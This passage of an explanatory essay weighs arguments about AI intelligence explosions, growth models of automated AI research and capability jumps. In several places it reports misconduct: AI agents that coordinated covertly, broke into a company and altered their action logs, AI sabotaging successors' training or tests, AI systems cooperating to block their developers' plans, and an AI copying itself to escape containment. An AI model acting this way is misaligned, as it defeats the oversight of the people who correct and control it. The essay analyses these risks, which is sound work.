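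Her fourth and fifth reasons concern human values. Writing down everything people care about is difficult, and an AI will tend to sacrifice whatever its instructions leave out. A self-driving car told only to reach the airport quickly has no reason to avoid pedestrians. This worry has weakened more than the others, since language models now pick up a great deal of common sense from human writing. Soares and Bensinger accept that even GPT-3, a 2020 model, could often give the approved answer to a simple moral problem, but they say they never thought this was the hard part.

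The harder part is Krakovna's fifth reason, that an AI could understand human values perfectly and not adopt them. People understand that evolution shaped them to reproduce, but they use contraception anyway. Salib describes a similar result in a simple AI, which researchers trained to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. Here too, the AI needed no self-improvement to learn to value collecting keys, which had merely gone along with the real goal of opening chests in training.

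The last reason is that containment is hard. A general AI with access to the internet could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, as viruses do now. It would need to be good at hacking, but not superintelligent. Krakovna notes that developers are likely to run large systems on clusters of machines or in the cloud, which makes them harder to isolate. Their size could also help defenders, since a system that needs a data centre can't hide on a home computer.

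Together, the six reasons make a good case that AI could acquire harmful goals, and that people could fail to contain it, with or without an intelligence explosion. They do less to explain where an AI would get enough power to cause a global catastrophe. For that, Krakovna mostly relies on people continuing to improve AI beyond human level. If AI levelled off near human level, the danger would have to come from large numbers of systems or from a few especially harmful skills.

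### A slow superintelligence

Yudkowsky no longer rests his case on an intelligence explosion. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis about superintelligence. The book's online companion includes *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which answers "Probably" and then explains why the thesis doesn't depend on the answer. The argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think it hardly matters whether this happens quickly or slowly.

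Yudkowsky and Soares think rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, but they use it to argue about timing. If sudden acceleration is possible, people can't safely wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything, because there might be very little time left by then.

Their argument no longer requires an intelligence explosion, but it still requires superintelligence. Critics often attack the two ideas together. A critic could refute this argument by showing that AI can't far exceed people, but not by showing only that it can't improve itself quickly.

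They are less convincing when they say that speed makes little difference to the outcome. If superintelligence took fifty years to arrive, people could study thousands of weaker systems along the way and correct what went wrong. To defend this claim about speed, they would have to show that all this practice would fail.

### The case for slow and manageable change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that such practice would mostly succeed. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They reject fast takeoff and expect AI's main effects to unfold over decades.

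They argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society are separate stages, each of which takes time. Electric generators had been common for decades before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings, reorganise work and retrain staff. Self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better software allowed more driving, which provided better data. That loop took over two decades because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road can kill somebody.

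Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect AI's role in it to grow gradually. But they say their main argument would apply even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Like Krakovna, they separate danger from self-improvement, but she expects danger without an explosion, while they think that even an explosion in research methods would not quickly transform the world.

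They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and propose to stop capable systems from acquiring too much power. A company can limit what an AI can access, monitor its behaviour, and install a mechanism that automatically halts it when something goes wrong. They also expect people to use AI to strengthen their own abilities, so the relevant contest would be between AI and people equipped with AI.

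This is a serious answer to the claim that slow progress would be just as deadly. It gives governments something to do with the extra time, and many technologies have become safer through regulation and experience. It works best where harm requires thousands of organisations to adopt AI, as with a gradual handover of decisions, because each has a chance to notice problems and pull back.

The argument that slow adoption limits the danger works less well where one user is enough to cause harm. A hospital needs approval, training and reliable results before it can depend on an AI system, but a criminal who uses one to attack the hospital needs none of these and can tolerate many failures. The history of electricity shows how long society takes to make good use of an invention, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon somebody can misuse one. Harm could also begin inside the company that builds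 a system, before the system has spread. Military AI could be another exception, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out of their analysis.

Krakovna anticipated the argument from slow progress and doubted that people would use the time well. Governments and universities react slowly, so even a takeoff of months or years could be too fast for them. Countries also struggle to cooperate, and it would take only a few reckless researchers to go too far. So how reassuring slow progress is depends partly on how well people act on warnings.

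### An AI that would rather not improve itself

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that built it, for much the same reasons that AI threatens people.

An AI trained to produce paper clips might come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a better successor on the same task, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient than bending, and come to value casting. By the first AI's values this would be a disaster, because the successor would take all the metal. A cautious AI would therefore hold off on training a successor until it had solved alignment, the problem of giving another system the goals one wants it to have. When Salib writes about what an AI fears or wants, he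 means only that a capable, goal-directed system would behave as if it had such attitudes.

What happens depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align its successors. Salib considers all six possible orders:

- If it recognises the risk before it gains either of the other abilities, it holds back from the start, and he rates the danger as low.
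- If it can improve itself first, then recognises the risk, and only later learns to align its successors, it improves for a while and then stops. He rates this as moderate.
- If it can align its successors before it recognises the risk, it never has a reason to stop. He rates the three orders of this kind as high, since the successors would share the AI's goals but not necessarily humanity's.

Salib expects the easiest problem to be solved first. Recognising the risk seems easier than self-improvement, which seems easier than alignment, so he thinks the most likely order is one that poses little danger. He predicts that progress will pause for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

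AI systems that fear stronger successors may be unable to prevent them. People currently decide whether to build stronger AI, and a company could train its models to help with the work or replace a model that refused. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the AI researcher Jeff Clune says he thinks humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI. One willing system would also be enough to produce a successor that the others feared. Salib answers that AI systems could cooperate to prevent this, perhaps more easily than people can. But AI systems that joined forces to block their developers' plans would already be partly out of human control, so avoiding an explosion this way would offer little reassurance.

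His argument gives some reason to lower the probability of an explosion, which is all he claims for it. He writes that self-improvement is "not a necessary condition for doom", because people might create superintelligence unaided. He also thinks AI well short of superintelligence could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, either through its own actions or because people used it as a weapon.

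### From "no explosion" to "no catastrophe"

Even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, AI could still cause a catastrophe unless every other route either never leads to dangerous AI or leads to a danger that people reliably stop in time.

The first option is very demanding because it requires that human researchers never build AI far beyond their own ability, that large numbers of human-level systems could not overpower people, and that no narrow skill is enough to cause a catastrophe. None of these claims about technology and the world's defences follows from the absence of an intelligence explosion.

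The second option allows dangerous AI to arrive but relies on people to deal with it. It needs at least four premises:

1. Without an explosion, dangerous abilities develop slowly enough for people to respond.
2. People recognise the danger while they can still do something about it.
3. Effective safeguards exist, and everybody whose cooperation matters adopts them.
4. The slow spread of AI does not itself cause people to lose control.

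Narayanan and Kapoor offer real support for the first three, especially for ordinary commercial uses of AI. The first is still doubtful, because a new training method might produce a sudden jump without any self-improvement. The fourth is doubtful because slow change gives people time to become dependent on AI as well as time to respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 30 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent with an explosion and 10 per cent without one. The total chance of catastrophe is then 19 per cent, of which 12 points come from cases with an explosion and 7 from cases without one. If the analyst learns that an explosion is impossible, their estimate should fall to 10 per cent, provided that the news doesn't change their view of the other routes. That large drop would justify moving some effort away from preventing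 an explosion. Reducing the estimate to zero would require a separate argument that the other routes can't lead to catastrophe.

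## When does AI that helps build AI lead to an intelligence explosion?

The chance of an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI's help would keep speeding up AI research or speed it up only once. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and this larger workforce then builds AI systems that enlarge it again.

Chan and 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI matches human experts at research and costs about as much to run as it does today. Leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

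A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each discovery may leave only harder ones to make. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard equation, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does with a fixed amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same data centre can do the work of twice as many researchers. The equation describes how fast A grows, written dA/dt. Ord starts from a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

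`dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)`

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for one another.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same and β is 1, the percentage growth rate of A halves every time A doubles. If β is instead 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 29 per cent with each doubling.

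The next step is to replace the people with AI. The number of AI researchers is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by how much work each unit of it can do. In other words, L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

`dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)`

If C doesn't change, everything in front of A is a constant, which Ord calls k. This gives the standard model:

`dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β`

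Efficiency gains now affect further progress in two ways. They supply more researchers, which λ measures, and they use up the easy ideas, which β measures. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and A's percentage growth rate rises. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If β is larger, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

Most technologies lack this loop. A better tractor helps a farmer, but it doesn't do agricultural research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

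### Two worked cases

Suppose k is 1, A starts at 1, and λ is 0.8. One unit of time is then how long A would take to double if it kept rising at its starting pace.

In the first case, β is 0.5, so r is 1.3. Each doubling of A raises its percentage growth rate by about 23 per cent, so the next doubling takes less time. The solution is A = (1 − 0.3t)^(−1/0.3), where t is time. A grows without limit as t approaches 1/0.3, or about 3.33, because 1 − 0.3t approaches zero.

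In the second case, β is 1.0, so r is 0.8. Each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by about 13 per cent. The solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5. By the time the curve in the first case becomes vertical, A in the second case has grown only about 13-fold.

| Time | A when β = 0.5 | A when β = 0.8 (exponential) | A when β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
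| 3 | about 2,150 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 3.3 | about 4.6 million | 27 | 12.6 |

AI does all the research in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. It would be hard to tell early on which curve the world was following, because the three values in the table are close together at time 1 and real measurements of AI progress are rough.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called the return to research effort, because it is easier to infer from past data than λ and β separately. A ratio above 1 means growth accelerates. The ratio is 1.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

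Most published estimates are above 1, but not by a comfortable margin. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 1.89 for language models, 1.26 for computer vision and 0.83 for chess programs. The computer vision range is 0.73 to 2.09, which is consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated and nothing else slowed progress, central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 would imply progress ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half. They caution that the data are limited and the model is highly simplified. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI researchers might duplicate one another's work either more or less than people do.

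### Why the curve may never become vertical

One of Ord's three corrections to the standard model concerns its result that any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. He shows that this result follows from the choice to raise A to a power. If AI researchers instead learn a little from one another, so that each one's output rises with the logarithm of their total number, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA log A. A then grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

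His second correction accounts for the time each cycle takes. A company has to design, train and test a better system before that system can help build the next one, whereas the standard equation assumes that each tiny gain helps immediately. If every cycle takes three months, there are four cycles a year and each adds a finite amount, so the curve can't become vertical, however large the gains are.

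The curve becomes vertical only if the cycles keep getting shorter quickly enough. Ord's example is a simple model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the cycles instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length would grow without limit and the curve would never become vertical.

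Ord doubts that the length of each cycle can get anywhere near zero. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the model good. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that make the most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaces slow human work, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off.

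The third correction is that A measures how much work a given set of computers can do, so the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and says the intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model. He treats the efficiency version as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

These corrections make infinite growth less likely, but they give little reason to expect a manageable pace. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because what happens later depends on parts of the curve nobody has seen yet.

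### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these models start from an implausible premise, that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this premise needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. His reasons are that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and that enormous growth in computing power has often produced much more modest growth in what computers can do.

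The growth equation already includes his point about ideas, as β. The usual reply is that the number of human researchers grows slowly, while AI researchers would multiply with every gain in efficiency. This shows how growth could accelerate, but it doesn't show that λ is larger than β. The evidence that λ is larger comes from a few small fields of computing.

The comparison between computing power and ability depends partly on how one measures ability. In Ord's example, the ratings of chess programs have risen at a roughly constant rate. The rating scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This uncertainty weakens both Thorstad's argument and confident claims that intelligence is growing exponentially.

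His point about slow parts of the process is harder to answer, because the standard model leaves most of them out.

### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

AI researchers would need computing power to run experiments and train new models as well as to think. Millions of them might have plenty of ideas but have to wait for chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs.

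The size of this bottleneck depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. If they do, a fixed stock of computers would support far more research.

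Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the most direct attempt to resolve the dispute. They used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how well one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much each team achieves. That would be expensive, but companies could instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the computing power.

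Some evidence suggests that better methods depend on more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If many improvements pay off only at large scale, some of what looks like progress in software would stop when companies stopped adding computers.

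Time could be a bottleneck even with plenty of chips. Training runs can take three months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. The more intelligent agents chose better hypotheses but could not run the tests any faster. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast.

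The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, so it isn't evidence for that claim. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. His argument is stronger for what might follow an explosion. A superintelligence trying to invent a new material might still have to wait for laboratory results.

However, assuming a fixed amount of computing power may be too pessimistic. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. AI companies already run a similar loop when they spend revenue from one model on chips for the next. This loop is slower than one through software alone, because factories and power supplies take years to build, and it can also meet political resistance.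 Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Capability and efficiency

Another weakness of the standard model is that it adds up research labour as if it were all of the same kind. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

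His own model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks that all need doing. AI can improve in two ways:

- Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much work AI does with each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

If the number of computers and human researchers stays fixed, an intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the tasks that people must do still limit progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has less and less computing power for each.

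Tadepalli calculates a return to research for each of the two, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency on fixed tasks, about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff, about 0.86. The result is 1.07, barely enough.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the trend in the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He combines this trend with data on how long different tasks take people, and estimates that each doubling in task length automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs a human. After removing the part of the trend that comes from larger computers, he gets a return of 3.45.

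Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs and found that both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on which inputs he considered plausible.

He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. It had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. A company could therefore automate one research task after another and still not get an explosion, because its computers couldn't supply enough AI labour.

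The capability estimate deserves some caution, however, because it assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. METR's tasks also have clear measures of success, while some important research work doesn't. A person may need only five minutes to judge whether a strange result is worth pursuing, but that doesn't make the judgment easy to automate. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't settle the dispute over that bottleneck.

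### How strong is the loop now?

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see today's use of AI in research as the start of the loop that Good described. Others think it is more like the switch from machine code to modern programming languages, which was useful but left people in charge of the work.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed index of how far AI has automated a company's research. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its research on models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how automated each was. The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest, Claude "leads" the work and people provide only high-level supervision.

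The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI at least does large pieces of the job under close human direction. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. It publishes only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks' ratings changed.

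The share of work that is automated is also a poor measure of how much faster research becomes. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before. A project would still take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. With 90 per cent of the work automated, it would be ten times as fast, and with 99 per cent, a hundred times. Under this pattern, known as Amdahl's law, most of the acceleration could come from automating the last few tasks. The calculation probably understates today's gains, because Claude also helps with the tasks that people still lead.

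OpenAI's main claim, announced in September 2026, is that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Chan and colleagues summarise the claim as AI routinely completing work that would take staff days. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

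Other figures from the companies measure how much they use AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in November 2026, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted. Such figures can rise without much effect on progress, because an AI that writes ten mediocre drafts does more work than one that writes a single good draft.

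The growth equation instead concerns whether models are improving faster than before. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Pistillo and colleagues cite a newer assessment by METR, which says AI is likely helping Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is an outside organisation, but its assessment covers only the tasks on which success is easiest to define. Even doubling the pace would fall well short of an explosion, since a year's progress would still take six months.

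According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic announced only that it may soon meet its own threshold for AI research, but Zinner reports that the company has already met it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent. In their data, 15 per cent more research effort makes methods about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly one point, so a 15 per cent productivity gain would be just enough to produce the next point.

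They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

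The fourfold figure comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also note that research output rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs computers as well as labour. Both problems suggest that the true figure was below 9 per cent. However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe each new point now helps more than earlier ones did. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over that period, but much weaker evidence about the next year.

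Chan and colleagues similarly write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Experts disagree about whether AI that helps build AI will lead to explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than people at leading AI companies. The company researchers know more about their own systems but also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

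### What an explosion would add to the danger

AI could cause a catastrophe without an explosion, but an explosion would make several dangers worse.

People would have less time to respond to each new danger. AI could also speed up protective work, including AI safety research, but not always by as much. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. They think defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly with software.

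The jumps between models would also be larger. If research were ten times as fast, a company that released a new model every six months would add five years of ordinary progress each time. Society usually learns about a technology from problems with its weaker versions. Ord worries that society would lose this chance, because the models that might have caused smaller, more instructive accidents would never be used.

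A third danger is that one flawed system could shape all those that follow it. An AI that does AI research could tamper with its successor's training data or sabotage the tests meant to reveal the successor's faults. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the wrong goals and is more capable of acting on them than the last. People would have trouble noticing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues also report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

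AI systems have already evaded their developers' controls. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working on separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real harm. The July attack didn't involve training a successor, but it would be risky to let agents that tamper with their own records do that work unsupervised.

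Finally, an explosion could widen the lead of whoever was ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest military advantage could become decisive, for example in cyberspace. Even the prospect of such a lead could start a conflict, since a state that expected to fall too far behind to catch up would have a reason to attack first.

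## Could AI far surpass people without improving itself?

AI has already far surpassed people at the board game Go without improving itself. AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, and within days it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Human researchers wrote its training method, and the program never altered it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the recent progress of Go programs was impressively fast and involved nothing he would consider a seed AI.

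Go is an easy case, because every game has a clear winner and a computer can play millions of them. For AI to surpass people in nearly every intellectual field, researchers would need similar results in areas where success is slow to appear or hard to measure. AI might reach that level gradually, as researchers build larger and better systems, or its capability might jump.

### Ordinary research past human level

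Suppose AI never contributes to AI research. Improvements in AI's efficiency then no longer add to the research workforce in the growth equation, so efficiency keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows unless companies hire more people or buy more computers. If β is 1 and the staff and the stock of computers stay the same size, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, and a tenfold improvement takes nine times as long as the first doubling.

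A slowdown alone would therefore not keep AI near human level forever. AI would stay there only if intelligence had an upper limit not far above our own, or if improvements became so difficult that people stopped paying for them. Krakovna gave good reasons to doubt that the limit is so low.

The more serious doubt is whether companies could afford to keep making models larger. According to the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in about four years. Companies can't afford many more thousandfold increases unless computing gets much cheaper or AI earns them much more. Without AI's help in research, progress might take decades, and it would give people a long series of slightly stronger systems to learn from.

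### How capability could jump

A jump would leave people without those intermediate systems. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* comes from Modeling Transformative AI Risk, a project that maps disagreements about dangerous AI as a network of linked questions. The paper describes several ways capability could jump without self-improvement. Some would take AI from well below human level up to it, and others from human level to far above it.

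Whether AI jumps to human level depends partly on what researchers still lack. If they have the right methods and need only more computing power, a jump will happen only if a system with slightly too little power is much less capable than one with enough. More computing power usually brings gradual gains, so that trend would have to break just short of human level.

If researchers lack an idea instead, that idea could be the last missing component of a machine that does very little without it. The project's example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A simulation that is 99 per cent complete presumably has far less than 99 per cent of those abilities. This mechanism produces a jump only if the other parts are nearly useless on their own. Today's language models don't fit that description well, because they are useful despite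 obvious gaps. One of those gaps could still be limiting their abilities a great deal, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates.

A jump is also possible without any such component if very few breakthroughs remain. The project assumes for simplicity that all remaining breakthroughs are about the same size. If two remain, the last one covers half the remaining distance to human-level AI. If fifty remain, it covers 2 per cent, which hardly anyone would call a jump. The project counts up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs as "few". It suggests that AI has had three paradigms so far and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs.

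These numbers are rough because the project hasn't settled on a definition of a breakthrough. The assumption that breakthroughs are equal in size also matters a lot, since one large breakthrough after forty small ones would still produce a jump.

The first system to reach human level could also overshoot it. If each new generation of AI gained ten points on some scale of ability, and only three points separated an average person from the best, AI could go from below average to better than everyone in a single generation. Such a jump requires improvements to come easily around human level. If they become difficult there, AI will more likely spend several generations within the human range.

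Any of these jumps would affect who controls advanced AI, because one project would presumably make the jump before the others. They would also undermine a popular approach to safety, in which people use AI systems they already trust to supervise slightly stronger ones. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that this approach could work even in a very fast takeoff if capability grows in small steps. After a large jump, the trusted systems would be too far behind the new one to supervise it.

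### Hardware overhang

The remaining mechanism is hardware overhang, a stock of computing power large enough to copy, speed up or enlarge the first human-level AI immediately. Suppose a company builds such an AI, and one copy needs 1,000 chips to work at a person's pace. If the company has 100,000 chips, it could run 100 copies or try to run one copy 100 times as fast.

| Job | One copy | 100 copies | One copy, 100 times as fast |
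|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate reports, each a year's work | 100 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| A ten-step proof, each step a year's work that depends on the one before | 10 years | 10 years | About 5 weeks |
| A laboratory test that takes a year to run | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

Engineers can't always make an AI faster, though in theory speed looks better than more copies. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and spreading the work over more chips speeds it up only until the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another. Copies are easier to add, and a large number of them may be dangerous even if none is more capable than a person.

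An overhang alone isn't enough to cause a jump. Suppose the company had already been using its 100,000 chips to run 100 copies of an AI nearly as good. The final improvement would then make those copies slightly better, with no sudden change. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* therefore treats overhang as something that enlarges a jump with another cause. For example, if the last missing component turns a nearly useless system into a human-level one, the company can run 100 copies of it the same day.

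AI companies now use most of their computers for models not far behind their best, so a sudden overhang is less likely than if human-level AI came from a neglected method. Such a method could also add competitors. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that cheap, powerful hardware might allow small teams, or in the worst case anyone with a personal computer, to create superintelligence. It suggests that large, well-funded companies could reduce this risk by buying the best hardware early, but acknowledges that this might also bring superintelligence sooner.

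### The argument from apes

The best-known argument for expecting a jump in capability comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Human brains are three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently, but they have no special engineering module that explains why people can go to the moon. Apparently, more of much the same thing made an enormous difference. Our ancestors didn't redesign their own brains, so if AI has a similar threshold, an AI could cross it without improving itself.

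Feedback can produce thresholds of this kind. In a nuclear reaction, each neutron leads on average to a certain number of new ones. If that number is 0.99, a reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has practically none left after 1,000 generations. If it is 1.01, there are about 21 million. A tiny change in the material can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Human culture may have a similar threshold, at the point where each generation passes on more knowledge than it loses. An AI that learned permanently from its own work might also cross such a threshold.

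Christiano, who expects an intelligence explosion but no jump before it, thinks the comparison with apes is misleading. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology, so it could easily have left simple improvements unused. AI companies are constantly looking for useful abilities, so they will probably find the simple improvements early.

This reply is good but incomplete, because companies don't look equally hard everywhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that companies have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. They may be neglecting some other important ability, much as evolution did.

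The history of technology also favours gradual progress. Most inventions depend on many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. Early guns were in several ways worse than crossbows, and muskets and rifles came only after a long series of improvements. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two kinds of exception:

- Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession.
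- Nuclear weapons had a physical threshold, and an almost complete bomb was no use to anyone.

AI attracts far too much money and effort to resemble early flight. Whether it resembles nuclear weapons depends on how general intelligence works, and nobody understands that well enough to say. The computer scientist Stuart Russell listed four abilities that AI still needed: understanding language, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing its own mental activity. Christiano would expect an AI that was good at three of these and mediocre at the fourth to be fairly capable. Researchers at MIRI would expect it to be far less capable than one good at all four. Today's uneven systems are useful, which is some evidence for Christiano's view, but this can't show what would happen if an AI gained the last missing ability.

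### A smooth index and a sudden gain

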